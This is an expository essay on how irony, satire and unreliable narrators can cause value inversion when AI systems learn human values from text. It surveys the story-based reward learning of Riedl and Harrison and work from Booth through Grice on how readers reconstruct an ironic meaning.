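# Irony, satire and unreliable narrators in texts read for human values

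## Learning human values from texts that may be ironic

In irony, the words state one view and the author holds another, often the opposite one. The poem that opens Stephen Crane's collection *War Is Kind* (1899) is a short example. Its speaker consoles a woman whose lover has died in battle with the words, "Do not weep, maiden, for war is kind." The speaker then consoles a child and a mother in the same terms, and between the consolations Crane describes regimental drums, a flag and a field of a thousand corpses. Critics generally read the poem as an attack on war and on the phrases people use to excuse it, but a reader who took the line literally would conclude that Crane approved of war and wanted the bereaved to stop crying.

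That kind of mistake now matters in practice, because some AI researchers have proposed that machines learn human values by reading what humans have written. The simplest way to do so is literal value extraction, which treats what a text's narrator or speaker says (the surface account) as what its author endorses. This is usually safe with a fable or a book of etiquette, but with Crane's poem it produces a value inversion, the error in which a literal reading credits a text with a value its author is attacking. An inversion is worse than an ordinary misreading, because a machine that learned "war is kind" would end up further from Crane's values than if it had learned nothing from the poem.

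### From stories to a reward signal

In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gave an early and fairly complete version of the proposal. They argued that a machine should learn values because no programmer can list in advance everything it ought not to do, and hypothesised that a machine able to understand stories could learn the values a culture holds tacitly. Riedl called this aim "machine enculturation" in *Computational Narrative Intelligence* (2016). Humanity has no user manual, he reasoned, but it has fiction, in which protagonists act out the values of their culture. He expected the task to need something like human-level comprehension, since stories rarely make their values explicit. His list of obstacles covered the everyday facts that storytellers leave out, flashbacks,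 metaphor and metonymy, but did not include irony.

The group built two programs, which together were much more modest than a reader of fiction. Scheherazade, which Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl introduced in *Toward Autonomous Crowd-Powered Creation of Interactive Narratives*, turns a set of stories about one situation into a map of how that situation normally unfolds. Quixote turns the map into rewards for a learning agent.

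In *Automatically Learning to Tell Stories about Social Situations from the Crowd*, Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues asked anonymous online workers to describe ordinary occasions. Thirty wrote about a fast-food restaurant and 38 about taking a date to the cinema. Workers had to use proper names for the characters, limit each sentence to one activity and one verb, and avoid compound sentences. A typical story begins with John driving to the restaurant, standing in line and ordering food. The program then grouped sentences with similar meanings from different workers, so that each group stood for one event, and estimated which events usually come before others.

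The map that results is called a plot graph. Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, define it as

G = (E, P, M),

where E is the set of events, P the set of precedence relations, and M the set of mutual exclusions. A precedence relation x → y means that x must happen before y, though not immediately before. A mutual exclusion means that two events never occur in the same story, as one visit to the doctor cannot both yield and fail to yield a prescription. Some events may also be optional. The graph therefore describes many acceptable stories, most of which no worker need ever have written.

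Quixote unrolls the graph into a "trajectory tree", in which every path from the root is one acceptable story, and keeps track of where on the tree the agent stands. The agent learns by reinforcement, that is, by trying actions and estimating from experience which ones bring the most reward in the long run. In Harrison and Riedl's test, moving to a new event e on the tree earned

r(e) = 10 × (share of the stories in which e occurs),

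so an event found in half the stories was worth 5. Every other state cost the agent 1. The figure of 10 was a choice that happened to work, and they expected it to need changing for other environments.

The test took place in Pharmacy World, a simulated grid with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy, where the agent had to bring medicine home. An agent rewarded only for getting the strong medicine would tend to steal it, because theft takes the fewest actions. After 200,000 practice episodes, the Quixote agent went for an examination, withdrew money, bought the strong medicine and went home. When both attempts at an examination failed (each had a one-in-four chance of failing), it got the weak medicine instead, which needed no prescription. In *Learning from Stories*, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl later showed people replays of this agent beside one rewarded only for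 bringing either medicine home. In 108 comparisons, viewers judged the Quixote agent more humanlike 74 times, the other agent more humanlike 20 times, and the two equal 14 times.

The result is real, but the agent acquired something narrower than a value. A LessWrong link post on *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* quotes Riedl as saying that Quixote had not learned the lesson "do not steal" and "simply prefers to not steal" after emulating its stories. A later experiment shows how much the learned behavior depends on the stories. In *Learning From Stories* (2016), Harrison and Riedl trained virtual characters for games on crowdsourced accounts of a bank robbery. When the robber was rewarded only for getting out with the money, he learned to walk in, open the cash register himself and leave. The researchers counted this as a failure, since in every story the robber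 dealt with the bank teller or the police. Quixote instead rewarded any action that advanced the plot, and the available actions included pulling out a gun. That is sensible if the aim is a believable robber, but it also means that the method cannot distinguish a story that recommends an act from one that merely shows it, let alone from one that shows it in order to condemn it.

The original work avoided these problems because its stories were literal by design. Irony requires a gap between what a text states and what its author believes, and workers describing a typical restaurant visit with one verb per sentence had no room for one. If a worker had tried a joke anyway, the sentence would probably have matched nobody else's, and the cleaning step discards sentences that match no group. For Pharmacy World, the researchers wrote the 213 stories themselves instead of crowdsourcing them. Riedl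 described the material in Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016) as very simple and "somewhat literal".

In the same interview, Riedl described a different long-term plan. He imagined giving a computer the stories of an entire society, from television, films and books, and having it infer the society's values, with the most common ones outweighing the exceptions. Those stories would include ironic ones. Riedl also explained that the system is named after Don Quixote because he learns a set of values from a set of stories. In Cervantes's novel, Don Quixote does this by taking romances of chivalry at face value, which leads to many injuries and much of the comedy.

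### Three ways of taking values from text

Few researchers would now build a plot graph by hand. Today a machine can learn values from text in three main ways, and irony can cause errors at a different point in each.

One approach is to classify or count the judgements that a text contains. Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, took 1,387 sentences from *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. They replaced the two names with pronouns and trained classifiers to tell acceptable conduct from unacceptable. The best classifier, a version of the language model BERT, was right about 91% of the time on sentences it had not seen, against 82% for a group of human participants. Finer distinctions were much harder. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Approaches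 for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories*, asked which of 13 principles, such as politeness, patience and cleanliness, a panel upheld or violated. Their text-only model picked the right one 32% of the time, and people did so about 14% of the time, though on a smaller set of examples.

The comic suits this method because anything Goofus does can be labelled wrong. Most writing has no character who settles the label this way. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) is about detecting 19 basic values, from a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in one sentence at a time. It warns that the cues are often implicit and may become clear only from the surrounding context. This problem is acute for irony, since nothing in the words "war is kind" marks them as ironic, and the corpses that reveal the irony are in another stanza. A classifier that reads sentence by sentence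 will record approval of war, and a count over a whole library will include that mistake.

Another way is to give a language model the whole text and ask for its moral. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, did this with 14 novels from 14 countries and compared the answers with 588 morals written by human readers in 14 languages. The morals from the two largest models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash (both since replaced by newer models), were close in meaning to the human ones, and human judges preferred them. The models' morals also varied less between languages and covered a narrower set of widely shared values. Wu and Piper deliberately avoid naming one correct moral per story. One reader may learn from "The Ant and the Grasshopper" that hard work pays, and another that those who have food should share it, without either being mistaken.

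Asking about the whole text at least lets the model take the corpses in Crane's poem into account. But the experiment cannot show whether models use such context, because both the readers and the models worked from Wikipedia plot summaries. A summary keeps the events but loses the narrative voice, which carries much of the evidence in an ironic novel. Several morals may be acceptable for one text, and readers may differ over what Crane's poem recommends, but "war is kind" is still a wrong answer.

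The remaining way is to train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, without posing any question about values. Whatever the model learns about right and wrong is a by-product. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which a simple linear classifier could identify moral categories from a model's internal activity, which suggests that large-scale statistical learning can produce moral concepts without anybody labelling them. The paper also notes that training mostly on English text can tilt a model towards the values of Western societies.

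The effect of irony is harder to predict here. Training rewards the model for predicting Crane's next line, whether or not he meant it, and does not require the model to work out his opinion. But the training text also includes critics' essays and classroom notes about ironic works, and the model may predict these better if it has some grasp of the difference between Crane's views and his speaker's. Value inversion is therefore possible, but the training procedure alone does not guarantee it.

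### Irony and its relatives

Several of these words overlap in ordinary use. Verbal irony is saing one thing while meaning another, usually the opposite, and expecting the audience to notice, as when a man looks out at the rain on the morning of a picnic and says "lovely weather". Sarcasm is verbal irony aimed at someone and meant to sting, such as saying "nice parking" to a driver who has taken up two spaces.

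Satire ridicules a real person, practice or belief, often by voicing the target's own views. In Jonathan Swift's "A Modest Proposal" (1729), an economist recommends, with careful arithmetic, that the Irish poor sell their infants as food. Swift's targets include the people who discussed the poor in that calculating tone. Parody imitates a particular work or style for comic effect. Isaac Watts wrote a pious children's poem praising the bee's hard work. In *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* (1865), Lewis Carroll kept the poem's metre but replaced the bee with a crocodile that smiles as it swallows little fishes. A parody need not be a satire, and Carroll's is not obviously an attack on hard work.

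A narrator is the voice that tells a story, such as the boastful adventurer who recounts his own life in Thackeray's *Barry Lyndon*. A speaker, here, is the invented voice in a satire, such as Swift's economist. Neither is the author. The critic Wayne Booth called a narrator unreliable when his account or judgements depart from the norms of the "implied author", the author a reader infers from the whole work. A satire often resembles a panel of the comic strip in which Goofus does the talking and believes he is Gallant.

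Inferring the author's values from such a voice involves three tasks that are easily confused: noticing that the text is ironic, identifying its target, and stating what its author values. A reader can succeed at one and fail at another. One reader may see that Crane cannot mean "war is kind" but mistake the target, thinking he is mocking the women for their tears. Another may see that he is attacking the official language of consolation but remain unsure whether he opposed all wars or only the lies people tell about them.

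A model can also state the right value without noticing any irony. The models that Wu and Piper tested leaned towards morals that nearly everyone shares, and a model with that habit might well answer that Crane's poem teaches the horror of war simply because poems about war are expected to teach that. Its correct answer would not be evidence that it had understood the line. The same habit would lead it to the wrong answer on a satire whose author held an unpopular view.

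## Booth's implied author and unreliable narrator

Few readers would think a poet who wrote "war is kind" meant it. Irony is harder to recognize in a novel told entirely by one character, because the reader may spend several hundred pages with a narrator who is intelligent, entertaining and wrong about what matters. Literary critics have a detailed theory of such narrators, most of which goes back to Wayne Booth's *The Rhetoric of Fiction*.

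In *The Rhetoric of Fiction*, Booth (1961) argued that an author cannot stay neutral and keep his own judgements out of his work, as many novelists and critics since Flaubert had thought a good author should. A novelist can refrain from comment and refuse to support any party or church, but he still has to choose whom to write about, what happens to them and how to describe it. Readers will form a picture of him from those choices. Flaubert had claimed that nobody knows what Shakespeare loved or hated. Booth agreed that the plays do not reveal whether Shakespeare preferred blondes to brunettes, but he thought they left little doubt about Shakespeare's view of selfish and cruel people.

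### The author, the implied author and the narrator

Booth called this picture the implied author, and described it as the sum of the choices that make up the work. It differs from the real author, since one writer may produce several. A reader who knew only Henry Fielding's *Jonathan Wild*, a satire on a criminal whom the narrator calls "the Great", would imagine a man absorbed in public affairs and the damage that ambitious people do. A reader who knew only *Amelia* would imagine someone solemn and rather moralizing, and would not expect the easy joking of *Tom Jones*. All three implied authors value generosity and dislike brutality, but they rank their values differently. Booth compared them to the versions of themselves that people present in letters to different people.

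The separation also lets critics avoid arguing about whether a novelist was sincere, which they cannot settle. Ford Madox Ford accused novelists such as Fielding and Thackeray of insincerity, saying that their virtuous passages did not express their own aspirations. Booth replied that the only sincerity that concerns a reader is inside the book, and that it depends on whether the events and characters bear out the values a trustworthy narrator professes.

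An author chooses a narrator as part of the work, like the plot, and even a narrator who says "I" is seldom identical with the implied author, the one a reader infers from the work. The narrator's opinions are evidence of the work's values, but a reader has to weigh them against everything else in it. Literal value extraction omits this step, but the omission is harmless when the narrator agrees with the implied author, as in most fables.

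### Unreliable, but usually not lying

Booth calls a narrator reliable if the narrator speaks for "the norms of the work" or acts in accordance with them, and unreliable otherwise. He identifies these norms with those of the implied author, meaning the standards, moral and otherwise, that all the choices making up the work express together.

Booth thought that unreliability was most often a matter of what Henry James called *inconscience*, in which the narrator is mistaken or believes he has qualities that the author denies him. Some modern novelists have used deliberate liars, as Camus did in *The Fall*, but Thackeray's Barry Lyndon conceals nothing when he boasts of having frightened his wife so badly that a smile from him made her happy. He is unreliable because he thinks this is something to be proud of. Huckleberry Finn makes the opposite mistake by claiming to be wicked by nature, while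 Twain quietly shows the reader his virtues.

A reader who checks only for lies will miss most unreliable narrators. Reversing whatever such a narrator says is not a better rule, because these narrators, as Booth stressed, differ in how far and in what direction they depart from their author's norms. James presents *The Spoils of Poynton* through the mind of Fleda Vetch, who comes close to his own ideal of taste and moral sense. A reader who reversed all her judgements would misread the novel much more badly than one who believed them.

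The problem also arises in third-person fiction, such as Jane Austen's *Emma*, which presents most of the story through its heroine's eyes. When a friend suggests that Mr Knightley might marry Jane Fairfax, the text reads "Mr. Knightley must never marry", without quotation marks or "she thought". The opinion is Emma's, and Booth cites the passage to show her lack of self-knowledge, since she later marries Knightley herself. According to *Revisiting 'Third-Person' Narrative Unreliability* (Álvarez-Amorós, 2021), early critics applied Booth's term to both first-person and third-person fiction, until theorists such as Marie-Laure Ryan argued that a third-person narrator could not logically be unreliable. Álvarez-Amorós defends the older practice by separating who speaks from whose view of events the words convey. Someone reading for values does not need this debate settled, because under either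 theory the sentence about Knightley is not Austen's opinion.

Readers often have to work out for themselves that a narrator is wrong, because no sentence in the book says so. In Faulkner's *The Sound and the Fury*, Jason Compson explains that he has nothing against Jews as individuals, only against the race. Faulkner adds no comment, and Booth thought that any comment would spoil the effect. Booth wrote that readers get the joke by drawing on their knowledge of the language, their logic and moral sense, and their past experience of bigots. He described this as a kind of collusion, in which author and reader agree behind the narrator's back on a standard that the narrator fails to meet.

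### What a narrator can get wrong

Booth wrote mainly about narrators who get the facts wrong or judge them badly. *Unreliability*, a handbook article (Shen, 2011), describes a finer scheme by the critic James Phelan, in which a narrator reports, interprets and evaluates what happened. A narrator can do each of these wrongly, which gives the "mis-" types, or insufficiently, which gives the "under-" types. The examples below come from an invented narrator, a retired headmaster writing his memoirs of a cold boarding school.

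| Type | What fails | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreporting | A stated fact is false | "No boy fell ill that winter." (A later chapter mentions the doctor's bill.) |
| Underreporting | A fact is missing | "The winter passed quietly," with nothing about the boy who died. |
| Misinterpreting | The explanation is wrong | "The boys cried on the last day of term because they could not bear to leave me." |
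| Underinterpreting | An obvious inference is missing | "Harris had begun to hide his hands when I came in, which I thought a curious habit." |
| Misevaluating | The judgement is wrong | "Beating the boys who complained of the cold was the kindest thing I did for them." |
| Underevaluating | The judgement does not go far enough | "Beating a boy with a fever was perhaps a little tactless." |

Misevaluating and underevaluating matter most to anyone collecting values, because they put a bad value directly into the surface account. A program that took the headmaster at his word would record that beating children is kind, or at worst a lapse of tact. Misreporting and underreporting are errors of fact, and many have no moral consequence. Misremembering the date of the first snow doesn't make the headmaster's values better or worse. These errors matter when a judgement depends on the fact. If he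 leaves out the dead boy, the beatings look milder than they were. Errors of interpretation also mislead indirectly, since a reader who believes the boys cried from affection will think well of the school.

Shen notes that the types often occur together, and that a narrator may be reliable in one respect and unreliable in another. A very common combination is accurate reporting with bad judgement, which readers can correct fairly easily. Shen cites Ambrose Bierce's story "Oil of Dog", whose narrator recalls helping his "honest" mother throw babies into a river that nature, he assumes, had thoughtfully provided for the purpose. A reader can accept the babies and the river as facts of the story, drop "honest" and "thoughtfully", and understand most of Bierce's meaning.

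Greta Olson divided unreliable narrators into the fallible and the untrustworthy. In Shen's summary, circumstances mislead a fallible narrator, whereas an untrustworthy one is unreliable because of his own disposition, and readers tend to excuse the first but grow suspicious of the second. Shen objects to the terms because Booth had used "fallible", "untrustworthy" and "unreliable" interchangeably, and suggests "circumstantially" and "dispositionally" unreliable instead. Shen also insists that an honest narrator is still unreliable if his account is wrong or insufficient.

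That seems right as a matter of definition, but Olson's distinction is useful for deciding what to discard. A child who takes a funeral for a party is wrong about the event, but that is no reason to doubt her when she says it is bad to make people cry. If a bigot has an excellent memory, a reader can accept his account of events and discard his moral judgements. The distinction is not always clear, though. Huck's low opinion of himself comes from what adults have taught him, which has damaged his moral judgement more than his grasp of events. Phelan has a separate category for such narrators. He calls unreliability "bonding" when it brings the audience closer to the narrator, and one of his subtypes is sincere but misguided self-deprecation.

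### Is the implied author one figure too many?

All of this measures the narrator against the implied author, a concept some theorists would rather drop. The living handbook of narratology's *Implied Author* (2013) collects their objections. Mieke Bal called the concept superfluous and thought it attracted critics for a dubious reason, which was that it let them condemn a text without condemning its author, or the reverse. Gérard Genette saw no need for a third party between the real author, who writes, and the narrator, who speaks. He reduced the implied author, which does neither, to everything the text lets us know about the author. Tom Kindt and Hans-Harald Müller objected that neither Booth nor his followers had shown how to identify the implied author of any given text.

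Álvarez-Amorós also finds Booth incoherent, with an "unresolved duality" between the implied author as a person and as a property of the text. In a single sentence, Booth writes both that the implied author chooses what we read and that we infer him from those choices. It is hard to see how the implied author could be both the maker of a pattern and the pattern itself.

Defenders of the implied author mostly give up the claim that it is a person and keep it as a set of values inferred from the text. According to the living handbook of narratology, Brian Richardson concedes that an implied author does not communicate anything, but holds that readers can still attribute values to an author they have inferred from a text. Shlomith Rimmon-Kenan argued that without the concept it is difficult to analyse a text's norms when they differ from the narrator's. The proposed replacements tend to support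 her, since each renames the thing that the narrator's views may conflict with. Kindt and Müller would speak of the "author" or of "text intention", and Ansgar Nünning of the totality of a text's formal and structural relations. Bal and Genette therefore have a good case against treating the implied author as an extra person, but a weak one against using the term as a label for a set of values.

Kindt and Müller's complaint about method is more serious in practice, because Booth's definition gives no procedure for applying his concept. Booth later proposed steps for reconstructing an ironic meaning, which partly answer the complaint.

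Seymour Chatman defended the concept on different grounds. He thought it discouraged readers from assuming that fiction gives them direct access to the real author's beliefs. The living handbook of narratology gives examples of how real and implied authors differ. In his last years, Tolstoy was much less convinced of many of his ideas than the implied authors in his late works are. Dostoevsky's late novels show a remarkable understanding of ideologies that he attacked vehemently as a journalist. Even a perfect reading of those novels would recover values somewhat broader than Dostoevsky's own, so people who want to collect human values from fiction have to decide whether they want the real author's values or the implied author's.

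### In the text or in the reader?

A more radical objection is that unreliability is something readers supply. Tamar Yacobi starts from the fact that readers meet inconsistencies and have to make sense of them. Shen lists the five ways of doing so that Yacobi describes. Suppose that a narrator gives his wife blue eyes in the first chapter and brown eyes in the ninth. A reader may decide that

- the author made a mistake (Yacobi's "genetic" explanation);
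- stories of this genre follow conventions that allow it ("generic");
- eyes can change colour in this fictional world ("existential");
- the oddity serves some purpose of the work as a whole ("functional"); or
- the narrator is unreliable, and has perhaps never looked at her closely ("perspectival").

For Yacobi, the unreliable narrator is one hypothesis among these, and a reader may later revise or abandon it. Ansgar Nünning wrote, more provocatively, that a pederast would find nothing wrong with *Lolita*, the novel in which Vladimir Nabokov has Humbert Humbert narrate his sexual abuse of a young girl. A reader who shares the narrator's norms sees no gap between those norms and their own, and Nünning concluded that the evidence for unreliability comes at least as much from the reader's mind as from the text.

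Shen, who sides with Booth, accepts that readers differ in this way but says that the pederast in Nünning's example has misread the book. On this "rhetorical" view, Nabokov put the gap between himself and Humbert into the text, whether or not a reader finds it. Shen also observes that "cognitive" or "constructivist" critics tend to revert to Booth's language when they discuss particular works. Yacobi, for example, writes that the unreliability of a self-conscious narrator is harder to "detect", which implies that it is already in the text. Nünning later proposed combining the two approaches and criticised the cognitive critics, his former side, for neglecting the author's role.

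The rhetorical and cognitive accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they serve different purposes. If the aim is to learn what an author values, missing the irony has to count as a misreading, and only the rhetorical account provides a standard for judging that. The cognitive account explains why readers miss it. Vera Nünning combined the two by keeping Booth's standard and studying how readers' assumptions in different historical periods led them to misread.

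### The circularity objection

Booth's definition also appears circular. To call a narrator unreliable, a reader must know the norms of the work and has to infer them from the text. In a first-person novel, however, every word is the narrator's, so the reader seems to need to know how far to trust him before using the evidence that would settle that question.

Booth came close to admitting this in his discussion of *Tristram Shandy*. He wrote that readers will notice the narrator's slips only if their own sense of "what is sane and sound" is closer to the author's than the narrator's is.

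Some evidence of unreliability does not depend on the narrator's judgement. Shen gives Rimmon-Kenan's list of signs: the narrator's views contradict the facts, the outcome contradicts an earlier report, other characters consistently disagree with him, or his language contradicts itself. Per Krogh Hansen sorted unreliability along similar lines, into conflicts within one narrator's account, conflicts between narrators, resemblance to stock types such as the madman or the naïf, and clashes with the reader's outside knowledge. (TUNA, a dataset for testing language models, later drew on this kind of narratology.) A reader can spot a contradiction with little more than attention and logic, and then use it to work out how far to trust the rest of the narration.

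Contradictions within a story help readers detect a narrator's factual errors more than his bad values. A bigoted narrator may be consistent, remember events accurately and have friends who agree with him, so nothing in the story need contradict him. Even an obvious clue may depend on the reader's morals. By the fifth paragraph of Fielding's *Jonathan Wild*, the narrator has declared that greatness consists in bringing mischief on mankind and goodness in removing it. Booth counts this as an unmistakable clue, but it is unmistakable only to a reader who already believes that causing mischief doesn't make anyone great. A machine meant to learn all its values from stories would therefore need a few values before it could safely read Fielding. It might learn those from plainer material, such as the comic strip about Goofus and Gallant.

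A reader who borrows norms from outside the text risks finding irony wherever an author's sincere views are unpleasant. If a narrator defends something repellent, the reader may decide that he is unreliable and that the author opposed what he defends. The living handbook of narratology warns that readers who do not tie the implied author to evidence in the text will only confirm the meanings they wanted to find.

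### How readers lose the distance

Booth called the gap between a narrator and the implied author "distance", and gave three reasons why readers lose sight of it. One is that the author doesn't warn them adequately. The opening of *Jonathan Wild* could be the work of a pompous but sincere biographer until the narrator announces his definition of greatness. In "The Shortest Way with the Dissenters" (1702), Daniel Defoe impersonated a fanatical Tory but gave no such clue, and his first readers took the pamphlet as genuine.

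Sometimes readers know that irony is present but cannot work out the norms behind it, because these are too subtle or too private. Critics still dispute how much of Gulliver's admiration for the Houyhnhnms, the rational horses of his last voyage, Swift shared. Defoe's Moll Flanders says that nothing in her life sank so deep into her heart as her lover's farewell, and that she would have begged her bread to go with him. She then feels in her pocket and finds ten guineas, his gold watch and two little rings. Booth was inclined to think Defoe meant Moll to betray herself here, while the critic Ian Watt thought Defoe shared her confusion.

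The remaining cause is a vivid inside view, which wins sympathy whatever the character is like. Anthony Trollope found it almost impossible not to feel friendly towards Barry Lyndon, although he knew Barry was a scoundrel. Samuel Richardson was distressed to learn that readers admired Lovelace, the villain of *Clarissa*, whose letters let him plead his own case. Austen used the same effect deliberately to keep readers fond of Emma despite her faults. A reader may see the irony clearly and still judge the character less harshly.

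All three causes can operate at once, and Booth thought they did in James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*. Some critics have read the hero's refusal of the priesthood as an artist's liberation, others as a soul choosing damnation. Booth counted at least fifteen articles and a book just on Joyce's attitude to the hero's theory of art. He suspected that Joyce had never quite made up his mind. If so, even the best reader may have no definite value to recover.

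*Lolita* is different, because Booth had no doubt about what Nabokov meant. Humbert describes his "paradise" at length and with great charm, and his remorse comes late and takes up much less space. Under Booth's theory, a reader has to enjoy the eloquence, reject Humbert's judgement of what he describes, and look for Nabokov's norms in the harm that Humbert unintentionally reveals. But Booth was guessing when he wrote that "many, perhaps most" readers would identify Humbert with his author more than Nabokov intended. His evidence was a handful of cases: the eminent critic Lionel Trilling, who could not accept Humbert's repentance as genuine; a magazine editor who attacked the novel as a defence of Humbert; and, for another book, a friend who had used *Brave New World* as pornography in his teens.

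Booth also saw why such cases are a poor guide to how many readers are misled. People who complain in print that a novel is corrupting always seem to be worried about other readers, while those it has misled do not write in to say so. Literary analysis can determine what inference a text requires, but not how many readers make it. Susan Lanser, a critic who calls herself an agnostic about the implied author, concluded in 2011 that we would learn more by testing how readers form a sense of the author than by continuing the debate.

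## How readers work out what an ironic text means

*The Rhetoric of Fiction* defined the implied author without explaining how to find one in a given book. Thirteen years later, Booth, in *A Rhetoric of Irony* (1974), went some way towards filling the gap by describing what readers do, usually in a split second, when they understand an ironic passage. A summary of the book, the University of Waterloo's *Wayne C. Booth. A Rhetoric of Irony, (1974)*, gives his four steps:

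1. The reader rejects the literal meaning, because it clashes with something else in the text or with something the reader already knows.
2. The reader tries out other explanations, for example that the author is mad, careless or joking.
3. The reader decides what the author knows or believes.
4. The reader settles on a meaning that fits those beliefs.

Booth ends his preface with an exercise for the reader. He thanks ten people and his wife, "eleven careful readers" who made 748 suggestions, "an average of 11.57 each". He says that he adopted every suggestion, including those that contradicted one another. The preface then stops mid-sentence, as he attributes any remaining faults to "the intervention or oversight of someone without whose".

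Readers can't take this literally, since 748 divided by 11 is 68 and nobody can follow contradictory advice. Booth may have been bad at arithmetic and the printer may have lost a line, or Booth may have been joking. A joke is more likely, because he has just called himself an "addicted ironist" and someone writing a book on irony is unlikely to have let so many blunders through in one paragraph. Most plausibly, he is making fun of the way academics write acknowledgements, while still being grateful to the people he names.

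Booth distinguishes irony from other figures of speech by the third step, in which the reader decides what the author believes. A reader of "all the world's a stage" has to reinterpret the sentence, but does not have to work out whether Shakespeare was serious. A reader who misses an allegory still gets roughly the experience that the author intended, whereas one who misses an irony misunderstands the text completely. Riedl's list of obstacles to learning from stories included metaphor, but on Booth's account irony is a much greater danger when values are extracted from a literal reading.

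### What gives an ironist away

Booth sorted the clues that start this process into five kinds:

- **A warning in the author's own voice.** It may be in a title or an epigraph, or in a statement outside the story that the author is not the narrator. Nabokov gave one of these.
- **A known error.** The speaker garbles a common saying, gets a famous historical fact wrong or shows ignorance that nobody could really have.
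- **A conflict of facts within the work.** Typically a plausible voice makes a claim, contradictions accumulate, and a more trustworthy voice then corrects it.
- **A clash of style.** The language does not suit the subject or the person supposed to be speaking.
- **A conflict of belief.** The text expresses a view that the reader doubts the author could hold.

None of these clues proves that a text is ironic. Booth cautioned that an author's explicit warning may itself be ironic, and a conflict of facts may only mean that the author was careless. The clues also work only for readers who share a good deal with the author, including a language, a culture and some experience of literary genres. Someone who does not know when a battle took place will not notice that the speaker has put it in the wrong century.

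A conflict of belief is the least secure clue, because a reader has to know something about the author's beliefs to see it. Booth also thought that all readers find irony hardest to detect when it mocks their own beliefs, and he listed prejudice among five "crippling handicaps", along with ignorance, inattention, lack of practice and emotional inadequacy. Skilled readers can make the opposite mistake of finding irony where the author intended none, because finding it is flattering. Booth gave an example of his own, involving a student who hunted deer.

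### Stable and unstable irony

Booth's steps lead to a definite meaning, so they apply only to what he called stable irony. The author intends it, which excludes accidents such as a fire station burning down. It is covert, so the author does not announce it with the words "it is ironic that". It concerns a particular matter rather than life in general. It is also fixed, so once readers have reconstructed a meaning, the author does not invite them "to undermine it with further demolitions" (Booth, quoted in The New York Review of Books). A reader who concludes that Crane detested the phrases people use to excuse war has no reason to then suspect that he was really mocking pacifists.

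Unstable irony undermines the literal meaning without putting a definite one in its place. Sometimes the reader can see that the author is attacking something but not where the attack stops. In the extreme case, the author treats the universe as absurd, so irony can undermine every statement, including the ironic ones. Booth's main example was Samuel Beckett. He pointed out that readers respond to Beckett with strong feeling, which would be odd if the works were as empty as some critics claimed, but a strong feeling is not a definite opinion. In a list of authors' values, it may be correct to leave the entry for an unstable irony blank.

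Long works usually mix irony with plain statement. Booth used Fielding and E. M. Forster to show how an author trains readers to tell one from the other, so that they do not suspect irony in every sentence.

### Three accounts of "lovely weather"

Philosophers, linguists and psychologists have mostly studied short remarks, and they disagree about what an ironic speaker is doing. Their main theories can all be applied to the same example, in which a man looks out at the rain on the morning of a picnic and says "lovely weather" to his wife.

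The philosopher Paul Grice assumed that people in conversation expect one another to be truthful. On his account, when the man says something obviously false, his wife assumes that he is still trying to tell her something, looks for a related thought that he could sensibly hold, and concludes that he means the opposite of what he said. Kao and Goodman (2015), in *Let's talk (ironically) about the weather*, repeat the standard objections that Grice did not explain in detail how the listener gets from the falsehood to that particular meaning, or why a rational speaker would say the opposite of the truth. Grice himself found another difficulty. If someone points at a car with a smashed window and says that all its windows are intact, the remark is just as obviously false, but it is baffling rather than ironic. He concluded that irony must also express a feeling or a judgement.

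Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson treat the speaker's attitude as central to irony. In their view, the man is echoing a thought he attributes to somebody, perhaps the forecaster who promised sunshine, and showing that he thinks it ridiculous. Wilson (2006), in *The pragmatics of verbal irony*, describes the speaker as tacitly dissociating herself from the thought she echoes. That thought can be one nobody has spoken aloud, such as the speaker's own earlier hope or a general expectation that picnics ought to have good weather. Sperber and Wilson (1998), in *Irony and relevance*, defended the strong claim that irony is always echoic.

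Clark and Gerrig (1984), in *On the pretense theory of irony*, proposed that the man is pretending to be someone with poor judgment, who could call that rain lovely, and to be talking to an audience ignorant enough to agree. His wife is supposed to see through the pretense and understand what he thinks of anyone who would say such a thing or believe it.

Under all three accounts, the listener concludes that the weather is bad, but the accounts differ on whom the man is mocking. If the forecaster had promised sun, the man is mocking the forecaster when he says "lovely weather". If his wife had insisted on this date against his advice, he could say the same words in the same tone and be starting a quarrel. Grice's rule does not distinguish the two cases, because the opposite of his words is the same in both. The other accounts do, because the listener has to ask whose view the man is repeating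 or acting out.

Defenders of the echo theory have replied to Clark and Gerrig that pretence describes parody well but fails to explain many other kinds of irony. Others combine the two theories. In Popa-Wyatt's (2014) hybrid account, a speaker pretends to hold one view, often a caricature, and in doing so echoes another that somebody holds or might hold. This account fits satire particularly well. Swift pretends to be an economist who proposes eating infants, which nobody in Dublin was proposing, but the economist's tone towards the poor echoes that of real people.

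### Why reversing the statement fails

Grice's account suggests a simple fix for programs that extract values by reading texts literally. A program could detect irony, reverse whatever the speaker says, and record the result as the author's view, which works for a remark like "lovely weather."

Reversing "war is kind" gives "war is not kind". Crane certainly believed that, but so does almost everyone. He was objecting to people who tell the bereaved otherwise, and the reversed sentence leaves them out. Reversing "A Modest Proposal" loses even more. The result is that the Irish poor should not sell their infants as food, which any reader could have guessed was Swift's opinion before opening the pamphlet. A record of Swift's values with only that entry would be accurate but nearly useless. To learn what he cared about, a reader has to recognize the people whose way of talking the pamphlet's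 narrator, an economist, has borrowed. Swift included some of what he wanted done in a list of real remedies, but nobody could work out that list by negating a plan for cannibalism.

Taking the opposite of what an ironic text says can also turn a true statement into a false one. A mother who looks into her son's filthy bedroom and says "I do love a tidy child" is being ironic, but she probably does love a tidy child. Reversal doesn't work on an ironic question, such as asking a man who is emptying the salt cellar over his dinner whether he would like more salt, because a question has no opposite. A satire also contains many sentences that the author meant literally. The economist who narrates Swift's "A Modest Proposal" complains that beggars crowd the streets of Dublin, which was true at the time.

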